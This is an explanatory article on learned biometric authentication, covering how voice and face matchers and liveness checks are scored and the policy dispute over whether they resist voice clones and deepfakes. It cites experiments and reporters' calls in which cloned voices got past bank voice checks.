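# Learned authentication and its resistance to generated fakes and adaptive attackers

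## How a learned gatekeeper decides and how its errors are counted

Authentication means checking that someone who asks for access to an account, device or building is who they claim to be. Older methods rely on something the person knows, such as a password, or has, such as a card. Biometric authentication relies on the person's own characteristics. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fingerprints, voices, faces, typing speed, mouse movements, gait and the angle at which someone holds a phone among these characteristics.

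In learned authentication, a machine-learning model turns input from a microphone, camera or login record into a score, and the system grants or refuses access based on that score. Phones unlock this way, banks score callers' voices, government services compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and employers' login systems score how usual a sign-in looks.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) traces speaker recognition back to the mid-twentieth century, when it relied on hand-picked acoustic features and simple statistics. Deep neural networks took over in the past decade and made the systems much more accurate. Voices also became easier to copy. In the 1990s, researchers got past an early voice system by playing back a recording, the first documented attack of its kind. Today's cloning tools can imitate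 a voice from seconds of speech.

All of this concerns verification, or checking whether someone is the person they claim to be. Searching a photo database to identify an unknown face is a different task with different error rates.

### From a voice to a yes or no

Before a bank can check the voice of a customer who phones to move money, developers train a neural network on recordings of many speakers, so that it produces similar outputs for two recordings of the same person and dissimilar outputs for recordings of different people. The bank's customers need not be among the training speakers. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a speaker matcher trained on more than a million utterances, totaling over 2,000 hours of speech.

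The customer then enrols by speaking a few samples, which the network turns into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that places the voice at a point in an abstract space. The distance between lists matters, but a single number has no plain meaning such as "pitch" or "accent". The bank stores the customer's list as the reference.

When the customer calls, the network turns the new audio into a second embedding, and the matcher compares the two, most often by cosine similarity:

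s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the reference and b is the new sample. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. For example, with lists of three numbers, a reference of (3, 4, 0) and a new sample of (4, 3, 0) give 24 / 25 = 0.96, while a new sample of (0, 3, 4) gives 12 / 25 = 0.48.

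Two recordings of the same person never score exactly 1, because a cold, a cheap microphone or a noisy street changes the sample. Hong and colleagues put the typical range for two genuine recordings of one speaker at 0.6 to 0.8. The bank therefore needs a threshold, a score above which the system accepts the speaker. Unlike a password, which is either right or wrong, a biometric comparison only makes a claim more or less likely, and NIST gives this as one of its reasons for restricting the use of biometrics.

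### The threshold and its two errors

A matcher can make two kinds of error at a given threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold never raises the FMR and never lowers the FNMR. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a matcher's accuracy in one number, though hardly any bank would run its system at that threshold.

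The table shows the trade-off with invented numbers. The last three columns are for three callers who all claim to be the same account holder: a stranger speaking in their own voice, who scores 0.15; a clone of the account holder's voice, which scores 0.66; and the account holder, who scores 0.72.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Stranger (0.15) | Clone (0.66) | Account holder (0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
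| 0.40 | 2% | 0.1% | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| 0.47 | 0.5% | 0.5% | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| 0.60 | 0.01% | 4% | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| 0.70 | 0.001% | 40% | rejected | rejected | accepted |

This imaginary matcher has an EER of 0.5%, at a threshold of 0.47. A bank would more likely choose 0.60, where one stranger in 10,000 gets in and one genuine call in 25 fails. Operators usually accept more false rejections to keep strangers out, because a wrongly rejected customer can try again or use another method. NIST asks for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better, in every demographic group and at one fixed threshold, and recommends an FNMR below 5%.

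Real matchers can do far better than the invented one. NIST's ongoing test of face verification algorithms compares them at an FMR of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that, at that setting, an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs in a category of border photos. Even an algorithm well below the top of the ranking is therefore very good at telling people apart when no one is trying to fool it.

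Many documents use the names false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR). These count whole transactions, each of which may include several attempts, where FMR and FNMR count single comparisons. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the certification rules of an industry body for login standards, give the formulas:

FAR = accepted zero-effort transactions between different people / all such transactions

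FRR = rejected transactions by the right person / all transactions by the right person

The false rejection rate (FRR) also includes attempts where the sensor never got a usable sample. Enrolling more than one finger raises a stranger's chance of being accepted. If each of B fingers has the same false acceptance rate (FAR), the combined rate is 1 − (1 − FAR)^B, so two fingers at 1 in 10,000 each give almost exactly 2 in 10,000.

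### Why a low false match rate says nothing about copies

In the table, raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.60 cuts the FMR two-hundredfold, but the system still accepts the clone at every step. It rejects the clone only at 0.70, where it also rejects two in five genuine calls.

The false match rate (FMR) doesn't measure resistance to clones because testers calculate it from recordings of real people. Under the FIDO rules, a laboratory records a group of volunteers and then compares one volunteer's samples with another's stored reference. If it compares a million such pairs and 100 score above a threshold of 0.60, the FMR is 0.01%. None of the pairs includes a clone, so the laboratory would publish the same 0.01% whether every clone scored 0.66 or none did.

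A better matcher, meaning one that scores strangers further below account holders, may not help against clones. A good clone reproduces the features the matcher measures, so its score can stay high while strangers' scores fall.

The invented score of 0.66 is plausible. Hong and colleagues set their threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01% and found that clones from three open-source tools had average scores of 0.558, 0.598 and 0.679. The system accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the tool.

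NIST states that the FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks", and the FIDO Alliance adds a similar note to its own formula. Google's engineers wrote in the Android Developers Blog (2018) that FAR and FRR describe a model's accuracy on random input samples and give little useful information about attacks. They introduced separate rates for attacks that use recordings or pictures of the owner and for attacks by people who mimic the owner.

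### The liveness check beside the matcher

Systems designed to guard against copies run presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, alongside the matcher. PAD scores whether a sample comes from a live person at the sensor. The system grants access only if the sample passes both the matcher and PAD.

Suppose the three callers also receive PAD scores, with a pass mark of 0.50. In this invented example, the account holder scores 0.93 and the stranger scores 0.95, since both are real people. The clone scores 0.20 and fails. The matcher rejects the stranger and PAD rejects the clone, so each check stops a caller the other would accept. If the clone came from a new tool whose output was not in the PAD model's training data, it might score 0.70 and pass both checks.

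Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, describe the online version of this arrangement, such as a bank uses to open an account. One part checks the identity document, a second matches the selfie to the document's photo, and PAD checks whether the selfie is fake. Active PAD has the user do something, such as blink or turn their head. Passive PAD works from the image or video alone.

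PAD has its own pair of errors, the APCER and the BPCER. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing PAD, defines both, along with a third rate, the IAPAR, which measures the whole system and not PAD alone:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks, all made with the same type of fake, that PAD wrongly classifies as genuine.
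- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that PAD wrongly classifies as attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks with one type of fake that get through the whole system, PAD and matcher together.

A bank should care most about the IAPAR, since an attacker has to get past both the PAD and the matcher. If the PAD passes 10% of one kind of mask and the matcher accepts 60% of those, the IAPAR is 6%. A genuine customer also has to pass both. With an FNMR of 4% and a BPCER of 1%, and if the two errors are independent, the customer is rejected about 5% of the time (1 − 0.96 × 0.99).

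NIST recommends an IAPAR below 7%. The FIDO Alliance certifies phone and token biometrics at two grades, with limits of 15% and 7%. A system can meet both the stricter limit and the usual FMR limit while accepting one fake in 15 and one stranger in 10,000.

The definitions specify the "same type of fake" because an average over all fakes can mislead, so the standard has testers rate each type separately. ISO/IEC illustrate this with two systems, each tested on ten types of fake with 100 presentations of each type. The first system detects 90% of the attacks overall and the second 85%. But the first detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, while the second detects 85% of each type. An attacker who finds out about the tenth type can get past the first system every time.

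Error rates measured for PAD generalize less well than those measured for a matcher. With a large, representative group of volunteers, adding more people should hardly change the FMR. Nobody can assemble a representative group of fakes, because the possible materials and methods have no known limit. ISO/IEC warn that error rates measured on one set of fakes cannot be assumed to hold for another, and that a different tester may get a higher or lower rate with the same type of fake. An FMR of 0.01% is therefore roughly a property of the product, while an APCER of 0% means only that the particular fakes those testers made did not work.

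BPCER is easier to measure, but it can shift too. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive PAD systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. The vendors had set the systems to reject 1% of genuine users. Counting only each system's result on its worst phone, two rejected more than 3% of genuine users in office light, and eight did in near-darkness. A vendor who gets complaints about this can loosen the PAD threshold, but that lets more fakes in.

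Some speech researchers fold both checks into a single score. Their tests use three kinds of trial: the target speaker, a "zero-effort" impostor who uses their own voice, and a spoofed sample. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026), a study of one such system, uses an EER in which impostors and spoofs together make up the side that should fail, as well as a weighted cost:

cost(t) = C_miss π_target P_miss(t) + C_non π_non P_non(t) + C_spoof π_spoof P_spoof(t)

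Each P is an error rate at threshold t, each π is how common that kind of trial is assumed to be, and each C is the penalty assigned to that error. Researchers divide the result by the same quantity for a default system and report the lowest value over all thresholds. The choice of π strongly affects the result. If one impostor trial in ten is a clone, and the system accepts 60% of clones and 0.01% of strangers, the pooled false acceptance rate is 6%, even though a clone of a customer's voice is accepted 60% of the time.

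In practice, the three groups overlap. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) shows this in a combined model's scores on ASVspoof 5, a public benchmark of genuine and faked speech. Some fakes score in the middle, where they overlap with the target speakers or the ordinary impostors. Most of these are adversarial attacks, designed to mislead a model.

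### Three kinds of opponent

The error measures only make sense together with the opponent they describe.

The stranger makes no attempt to imitate anyone. For example, someone might find a lost phone and hold it up to their own face. FMR and FAR measure this case.

Some attackers use a ready-made fake, such as a photo, a mask, a recording or a clone from an off-the-shelf tool, without modifying it. NIST notes that biometric characteristics are not secrets, because anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on what they touch. The voice cloning tools that Hong and colleagues list need between half a minute and half an hour of the target's speech. APCER and IAPAR measure how often such fakes succeed, but only for the fakes that the testers tried. Android's testing guide for phone makers, *Measure biometric unlock security*, separates the spoof acceptance rate, which covers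 replayed samples, from the false acceptance rate, and adds an imposter acceptance rate where mimicry is a realistic threat.

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. Even someone who tries something else after a system rejects printed photos is adapting. No standard percentage measures how well a system resists such attackers, because the result depends on their skill, money and patience, and because repeated attempts help them. ISO/IEC instead grade "attack potential", meaning the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation, and report the most successful type of fake at each grade. Kamel and colleagues conclude from 86 studies that adaptive attacks can get past the existing countermeasures for voice. But they also report that tiny changes to a sound file, tuned against a model the attacker can inspect, often stop working once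 a loudspeaker plays the file into a room.

### Where the fake enters and where the comparison happens

In a presentation attack, the attacker puts a fake in front of the sensor, such as a photo held up to the camera or a recording played into the microphone. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds forged or replayed data into the system in place of what the camera or microphone captured. The same deepfake video can be used for both. If it is played on a tablet in front of a phone's camera, presentation attack detection (PAD) may pick up the screen's glare or flatness, but those cues are absent if the video is injected as a file.

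Test results for presentation attacks do not carry over to injection attacks. The ISO/IEC standard for presentation attack detection (PAD) covers only attacks at the capture device. A separate European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection. In the FIDO Alliance's programme for online face checks, vendors document their protection against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents but does not attempt the attack. A vendor can therefore hold a PAD certificate without its system having been tested against injected video.

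How much injection matters depends on where the comparison takes place. In local matching, the sensor, the stored reference and the matcher are all in the user's device, and a match unlocks a device-bound key, a secret cryptographic key that never leaves the phone or token. At login, the server sends a fresh random number, and the phone captures the user's face or finger and compares it with the stored reference. If they match, the phone signs the random number with the key, and the server checks the signature against the public key it has on file. The server receives proof that somebody unlocked this device, but not the face or finger data or the match score.

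In Apple's Face ID, for example, the camera system digitally signs the images and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a protected processor that does the comparison, according to Apple's security guide. Apps receive only a success or failure result. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone is less than one in a million with a single enrolled face, and the phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts. Apple warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The one-in-a-million figure again covers only strangers. Apple says it trains neural networks to resist masks and other spoofs but gives no rate for them.

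To fool a local match, an attacker needs a good fake and the victim's phone. Remote matching removes the need for the phone. The user's device sends a sample to a server, which runs PAD and the matcher and makes the decision. The bank's voice line and the selfie check for a new account both work this way. The attacker can try one account after another from anywhere, and the server has to judge data from a device that may belong to the attacker. NIST recommends local comparison because attacks on a central verifier can reach a larger scale. If an agency compares centrally, NIST requires it to authenticate the sensor or device before capture and to protect the channel between it and the verifier.

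### Behaviour and anomaly scores

Voice, face and fingerprint checks happen at login. Behavioural biometrics, such as typing rhythm and mouse movement, can keep running during the session without asking anything extra of the user. An anomaly score is a looser check that needs no sample of anyone's body. It measures how far a login or session departs from what is usual for the account, using signals like location, network address, browser language and the pace of activity. NIST treats behavioural biometrics and anomaly scores as ways to monitor a session, and says that when something looks like fraud, the service should ask the user to authenticate again, end the session or alert its staff. The two familiar errors here are flagging a genuine session and missing an intruder's. An anomaly score can make both because it measures how unusual a session is rather than who is using the account. It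 can flag a customer on holiday with a new phone, and miss an intruder who uses the customer's own laptop at the customer's usual hour.

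## Three views of what a biometric or behavioural score may decide

A bank that scores a caller's voice must decide whether the score is enough to grant access to the account, counts only as one proof alongside a phone or a PIN, or should not be used. OpenAI and two American civil-liberties groups want remotely judged biometrics, especially voice, kept out of such decisions. Companies that sell face and voice checks think a product that passes independent tests should be enough on its own. NIST, the Canadian government and several banks accept a score only alongside other proof.

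### Removing remotely judged biometrics

In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from one 15-second recording, and decided against a general release. OpenAI encouraged phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told bankers at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint. He called it crazy that some institutions still let a voiceprint authorise large transfers, and he expected convincing video clones soon. He added that holding a model back does little good, because somebody else will release one.

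Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, a firm that specializes in attacks that trick people, gave similar advice a year before OpenAI. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice* describes how a reporter used a cloned voice to get into their own Lloyds account in 2023. Tobac told the reporter that organizations relying on voice should switch to something secure, "like multi-factor authentication, ASAP". Multi-factor authentication means asking for two or more different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone.

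In comments on a NIST draft, the civil-liberties groups EPIC and ACLU (2023) also argued against face biometrics. They do not object to every biometric, but they want agencies to stop repeatedly collecting faces over the internet and to rely instead on checks inside the person's own device, with staff available in person or live online for those who need them.

Put together, the case has five steps:

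1. Faces and voices are not secrets. Tobac pointed out that an attacker can clone a voice without ever dealing with its owner.
2. Nobody can replace them. In Government of Canada's *Biometrics* (2024), officials advise people to enrol another trait if someone copies the first, which works for fingers but not for someone's only voice. NIST mentions techniques for revoking a stored biometric template, though few systems offer them, and revoking the template does nothing about a clone of the voice itself.
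3. Copying is cheap. The Vice reporter's clone cost nothing.
4. A remote verifier receives only data, so it has to tell a copy from the original by the signal, perhaps with some evidence about the device that sent it.
5. Generators keep improving, and every improvement calls for new checks that honest users have to get through.

If all five hold, a remote check will accept copies sooner or later, and the operator may not notice when that starts.

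EPIC and the ACLU focus mainly on the last step. They call it an arms race and argue that a government should not enter one, because constantly changing checks shut out people who need a service. During the pandemic, US states made applicants for unemployment benefits upload documents and selfies through the company ID.me, and people whose automated check failed could wait hours in an online queue. This harm comes from rejecting genuine people, so a vendor can't resolve it by showing that its system blocks every fake.

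Parts of their submission are out of date or were weak from the start. They wrote that liveness testing had no standards, but the international standard for testing PAD dates from 2017. They also cited a 2021 study in which deepfakes got past face recognition 85% to 95% of the time. That figure supports the third step, that copies are easy to make, but has little bearing on the fourth, because face recognition and liveness checks are separate tasks.

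OpenAI has interests of its own, since it sells synthetic speech. Its position is also awkward, because the same announcement proposes that any widely available cloning service should use voice authentication to confirm that the speaker agreed to the cloning. A clone good enough to fool a bank could presumably fool that check too. The proposal makes sense only if a voice score may still decide less serious things than access to money.

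### Trusting systems that pass independent tests

The vendors accept most of the first three steps and reject the conclusion. iProov, a British company that sells face verification, acknowledged in comments on NIST's 2024 draft that thieves can take a picture from social media. It argues that this doesn't matter if the system can tell that a live person is in front of the camera. FaceTec, an American face-liveness vendor, makes the same point in *NIST 800-63-4*, a 2023 submission, by quoting the computer scientist Dorothy Denning: "It's 'liveness,' not secrecy, that counts."

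They start from the premise that a login should establish who is there. Knowing a password or having a phone doesn't show this, because people share passwords and thieves take phones. A face does, provided that its owner is present, which the liveness check is meant to establish. Laboratories can measure how often a liveness check fails under attack, but nobody has a comparable error rate for phones in the wrong hands.

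iProov therefore asked NIST to drop one of its reasons for limiting biometrics, which was that they are probabilistic while other proofs are deterministic. FaceTec had made the same objection a year earlier. The companies have a point, because a server can verify a cryptographic signature with near certainty, but concluding that a particular person signed still requires a guess about who holds the phone.

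Some liveness checks do very well in the published US government tests and others do badly, and vendors argue that a bad result counts only against the product that got it. Buyers need a way to tell the products apart. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, said that companies tend to trust a vendor's own figures, according to IT Brew's *FIDO Alliance announces identity proofing certification* (2024). The FIDO Alliance (2024) therefore launched a programme in which outside laboratories test selfie checks for accuracy, liveness and bias. In Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*, Shikiar also argued that a strong login is of little use if an impostor can get through a weak check when the account is first opened. Ajay Amlani of iProov told IT Brew that standards and testing would "weed out" the poorer products.

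Twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, ValidSoft, which sells voice authentication, defended the technology in *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024), calling the idea of stepping back from voice "misguided and incorrect".

All of these companies would earn more if the argument were accepted. iProov was the first vendor to get the FIDO face certificate. The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification* lists winning customers and generating revenue among the benefits of certification, and its *Battling Deepfakes with Certified Identity Verification* calls independent testing a "market differentiator". iProov also asked NIST to remove the requirement for a physical authenticator, such as a phone or token holding a key, which would have let a face check like its own stand alone. These interests don't make the reasoning wrong, but they are a reason to look for outside numbers on how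 well the products work. FaceTec, for instance, offers up to $600,000 to anyone who can beat its system. It reports in *NIST 800-63-4.2pd* (2024) that it has fended off more than 150,000 attempts, but does not give the number that succeeded or describe how skilled the attackers were.

iProov's claim that a physical authenticator "adds nothing" goes too far. Its reasoning is that a phone is easier to steal than a live face is to fake. But if the system demands both, an attacker has to beat both, and a weak second lock doesn't weaken the first. Suppose a fake face passes once in 100 tries and the attacker has the victim's phone in one case out of ten. If the two are independent, the attacker gets in once in 1,000 tries. The claim would hold only if the phone could replace the face check, for example during account recovery.

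iProov has a better argument about the cost of combining checks. It cites John Daugman, a Cambridge professor, who showed that joining two tests improves one kind of error and worsens the other. Take one test with an equal error rate of 1% and another with 5%, and suppose their errors are independent. Requiring both cuts false acceptances to 0.05% but raises false rejections to 5.95%, so the pair makes more errors overall than the better test alone. iProov uses this against pairing software with human examiners. It counts for less against a device-bound key, which rarely fails for the person holding the device, and a bank may happily trade some rejected customers for fewer break-ins.

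FaceTec itself describes a fraud that no liveness check can stop. A criminal buys a forged identity document with a victim's details and the criminal's own photo on it. The criminal's face is live and matches the document, so the service links it to the victim's name and recognizes it at every later login. FaceTec's remedy is to compare the selfie with the photo the issuing authority has on file.

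### Asking for other proof as well

NIST's guidelines require a biometric score to be used with a physical authenticator and rule out voice comparison, so NIST is close to OpenAI on voice and between the other two views on faces and fingerprints. Besides the weakness of the false match rate against impersonators, the guidelines give two reasons for limiting biometrics that don't depend on how good the fakes are. A liveness result is only as reliable as the sensor and software that produced it, and storing many people's biometrics centrally creates a privacy risk.

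The positive case is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a bank's matcher accepts 60% of clones, and an attacker with a clone has the victim's phone one time in 1,000. If the bank requires both the voice and the phone, and the two checks fail independently, the attacker succeeds in 0.06% of cases. Requiring the phone also makes the attack hard to repeat on many accounts. In KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login* (2024), James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit, said that identity criminals prefer easy methods that work on many people at once, and concluded that the risk of voice cloning to any one customer was fairly low.

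The arithmetic works only if the attacker lacks the second proof. In the Lloyds experiment, that proof was a date of birth. If 95% of attackers know the victim's date of birth, a 60% success rate falls only to 57%. Lloyds told Vice that its "layered approach" gave customers the right protection, that voice was safer than security questions, and that it had seen no fraud against its customers involving a synthetic voice. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* describes the voice as unique, like a fingerprint, but being unique does not protect a voice against cloning.

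Wells Fargo also told KQED that it uses layers, and that a voice match alone never gives access to an account. Eva Velasquez, who heads the Identity Theft Resource Center, said a bank may also check the caller's location and whether it recognises the device. She compared the layers to a bundle of twigs that nobody can snap. The Canadian guidance calls for a biometric plus a password or PIN. The UK guidance *Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems*, which covers doors and buildings, recommends biometrics particularly in combination with another factor, and leaves the choice between one factor and several to a risk assessment.

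Customers often have no way to check how much weight a bank gives to their voice. BISI's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* describes a shift away from trusting voice as the main proof of identity, but lists Britain's tax authority and major retail banks among the organizations that use it. In November 2025 a Halifax customer asked to enrol in voice recognition, and the bank refused without giving a reason. The Financial Ombudsman Service found in *DRN-6253088* that Halifax uses voice as one of several security measures, that its choice of security systems is mainly a commercial matter, and that the bank may decline to discuss them.

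Some operators use scores only to ask for more proof, never to grant access. British banks watch for small changes in how someone handles a device and also monitor transactions, according to Which?'s *The 5 biggest banking security threats and how to avoid them*. An attacker who fools the model must still pass the ordinary login. The bank loses this protection if it skips other checks whenever a session looks normal, because the score is then granting access.

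EPIC and the ACLU think even this limited use may do harm. People who are blind or have a neuromuscular condition move a mouse differently, so a model may flag them more often. Researchers have also used mouse movements to look for signs of Parkinson's disease and cognitive impairment, so a bank's fraud monitoring could reveal medical information. The two groups told NIST that algorithmic risk scoring was not "ready for prime-time" and that anyone flagged needs a way to appeal.

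### The disputed points

Nearly everyone here agrees that faces and voices are easy to obtain and that a matcher alone won't stop good copies. They disagree on five points.

1. Whether fakes pass. Altman's claim is about voiceprints in general, while ValidSoft and iProov say that strong products still work. If ordinary fakes often beat the leading systems, certification has little to offer. If they almost never do, the case for removal depends mainly on better fakes to come and on the cost to honest users.

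2. Whether detectors keep up with new generators. iProov told NIST that it finds three or four new threats a week and that the best algorithms change about as often. The company presents this as a strength, but EPIC and ACLU would see in it the arms race they want governments to avoid. The useful evidence is how much a detector's accuracy falls on a generator it has never met, and how long it takes to recover.

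3. Whether the verifier can trust the capture device. FaceTec wanted NIST to require checks on the sensor and device, where the draft only recommended them. iProov considers instructions such as "turn your head" increasingly obsolete, because attackers can inject live video that follows them. EPIC and ACLU would rather have the phone itself compare the face. FaceTec objects that the phone's stored face has no link to the bank's account, so a match shows only that the person is someone enrolled on that phone.

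4. Whether test results survive adaptation. The 2024 draft recommended that fewer than 15% of impostor attacks get through the whole system, and FaceTec called that limit "effectively meaningless". Once a criminal finds a fake that works, they use it every time, so the share of real attacks that succeed climbs well above the laboratory figure. FaceTec wanted a limit of zero; NIST settled on 7%. Even a perfect result would leave room for doubt: 300 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence, and only for the kinds of fake in the test. iProov concedes that a laboratory result describes one moment and relates poorly to real conditions. Such a test typically takes 30 days, during which a vendor that updates several times a week would have replaced the tested version many times over. iProov would rather have vendors test every update themselves,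 with outside auditors checking the process, but that gives up some of the independence that makes certification persuasive.

5. Whether the alternatives are better. Tobac's advice assumes that they are. iProov replies that a thief can take a phone and force its owner to reveal the passcode, though the same thief could force the owner to look into a camera. It also cites an experiment from 2014 in which passport officers accepted a photo of the wrong person in 15% of trials, a problem for anyone who wants human staff as the fallback. Which? found that Halifax and MBNA let customers reset their app login with card details and a code texted to the same phone, and called this too weak. A bank that dropped voice and went back to security questions might be no safer, while one that moved to device-bound keys would face different risks, mostly around lost phones and account recovery.

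## Can a speaker check tell a person from a clone of their voice?

OpenAI wants banks to stop using voice as a login, and NIST already rules it out, but ValidSoft says good products still work. Experiments can show who is right by measuring how often clones get past the voice matcher and how often a detector running alongside it catches them. Researchers have measured both many times, though seldom on a real bank's phone line.

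### Why clones score high

A cloning system starts much as a speaker matcher does, by reducing a short sample to a representation of the voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the usual design, in which an encoder network produces this representation and a decoder applies it to new text (text-to-speech) or to a recording of someone else talking (voice conversion).

Some voice cloners and speaker matchers also share a training method. *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021) tested a text-to-speech cloner against Resemblyzer, an open-source matcher. The developers of both had used the same loss function, the penalty that training tries to shrink. This loss is small when two recordings of one person land close together in the embedding space, and large when recordings of different people do. A network trained this way keeps whatever stays constant about a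 speaker, such as the resonances of the throat and mouth, and discards the words, the microphone and the noise in the room. The cloner therefore copies the traits that the matcher measures.

Suppose cloning became perfect, so that the clones varied in just the way that genuine recordings of the person do. Their scores would spread out exactly like the account holder's own, and at every threshold t

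share of clones accepted at t = 1 − FNMR(t)

If clones of customers' voices scored as well on a speaker check as the customers themselves, a bank that wrongly rejects 4% of genuine calls would accept 96% of the clones. To reject half of the clones, it would also have to reject half of its genuine calls. Real clones are imperfect, so they tend to score lower than the voice's owner. The check can only use this difference in scores to tell them apart, and the difference shrinks as cloning improves.

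A better matcher can make it easier to tell real voices from clones again for a while. Wenger and colleagues repeated a 2015 attack that used older, statistical speech synthesis. The attack fooled older matchers in 90% to 98% of tries, but Microsoft's Azure service accepted at most 11% of the samples and Resemblyzer accepted none.

A clone can fail a speaker check even when the check and the cloning tool were trained in the same way. Resemblyzer accepted every text-to-speech clone of one group of speakers, and Wenger and colleagues thought the likely reason was the loss function it shared with the cloning tool. That can't be the whole explanation, because the voice-conversion tool in the same study relied on the same kind of encoder, yet Resemblyzer accepted 8% of its clones for one group of speakers and none for another. A cloning tool also needs a decoder that can turn the encoder's representation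 into convincing sound, and not every decoder could do that in 2021.

### From the 2021 experiments to the reporters' calls

Wenger and colleagues also sent Azure 13,000 synthetic samples imitating 90 people. With plenty of clean speech to copy from, Azure accepted 29.5% of the text-to-speech clones for one set of native English speakers and 21.5% for another. For 62.5% of these speakers, Azure accepted at least one of ten cloned phrases. If every clone had a one-in-four chance of being accepted, that figure would have been about 95%, so the accepted clones were concentrated among certain speakers.

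The acceptance rate for clones varied partly with the speaker's sex and accent. In one set of speakers, Azure accepted 47.3% of the clones of women and 7.8% of the clones of men. It accepted clones of native English speakers twice as often as clones of non-native speakers. The average acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to an individual customer's risk.

Two consumer products did no better. Fourteen volunteers set up voice login on the messaging app WeChat and voice profiles on Amazon's Alexa, then played clones of their own voices to their devices over a loudspeaker. Nine got into WeChat, although on average fewer than two of each person's six samples worked. Alexa accepted 62.2% of the cloned commands as genuine, including requests to read out email. It also sometimes gave the same access to a different person's real voice, so a loose threshold probably contributed as much to the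 Alexa figure as the quality of the clones did. When Wenger and colleagues added noise to the recordings they cloned from, none of the clones passed Resemblyzer or Azure.

Reporters then tried voice clones on live bank phone lines. In 2023 a Vice reporter got into a Lloyds account with a clone made from a sample of about five minutes, according to IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank’s voice ID security* (2023). That April, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal got a clone past the voice check on Chase's phone line. In November 2024 the BBC's Shari Vahl called Santander and Halifax. She got past the voice check with a recording of the clone saying "My voice is my password", according to Devlin's *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems* (2024). Vahl's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* describes current clones as almost indistinguishable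 from the real thing.

These calls show that real banks have accepted clones. They can't show how often it happens, because each reporter tested their own account and had the personal details, and failed clones rarely make the news. A fixed phrase like Vahl's gives the bank little protection. Asking for a different phrase each time would stop a thief who has only an old recording, but not one with a text-to-speech clone, which can say any phrase.

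Since 2021, voice cloning has moved from research code to ordinary websites, and the clones sound better. Speaker-matching systems have also changed, and vendors now commonly sell clone detectors with them. The 2021 acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to any product on sale today.

### Hong and colleagues' test of the matcher

Hong and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and WeBank, a Chinese online bank, made the most direct recent measurement. They randomly picked 25 men and 25 women from a public collection of Mandarin speech and trained three open-source cloning tools on 20 minutes of each person's voice. Each tool then produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person, for a total of 50 hours.

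With its threshold set to let in one stranger in 10,000, the matcher accepted 56.2% of the clones from one text-to-speech tool, 82.7% of those from another, and 43.1% of those from a voice-conversion tool.

The abstract goes too far in describing this as bypassing commercial systems. Hong and colleagues trained the matcher themselves, using a well-known research design and VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrity speech. A vendor would probably have tuned its matcher on phone calls and added a detector. The attacker also had twenty minutes of clean speech, which is easy to find for a podcaster but much harder for most bank customers. The rates apply to a good generic matcher used alone against clones made under favourable conditions.

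The threshold may also be less reliable than it looks. Hong and colleagues set it on a development set. If that set was the ten speakers they had put aside for development, it contained only 45 different pairs of people, which is little data for estimating a rate of one in 10,000.

A more serious gap is that they give no genuine acceptance rate beside the bypass rates, so readers can't tell whether a stricter threshold would have stopped the clones without rejecting too many real customers. Their other numbers allow a rough estimate. Clones with an average score of 0.558 got through a little less than half the time, and clones averaging 0.598 a little more than half. If each tool's scores spread evenly around their average, the threshold must lie between the two, near 0.58. Hong and colleagues put typical genuine scores at 0.6 to 0.8, so most real customers probably passed. But stopping even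 half of the best tool's clones would take a threshold of about 0.68, which is well inside the genuine range, so a good many real customers would fail.

### A detector beside the matcher

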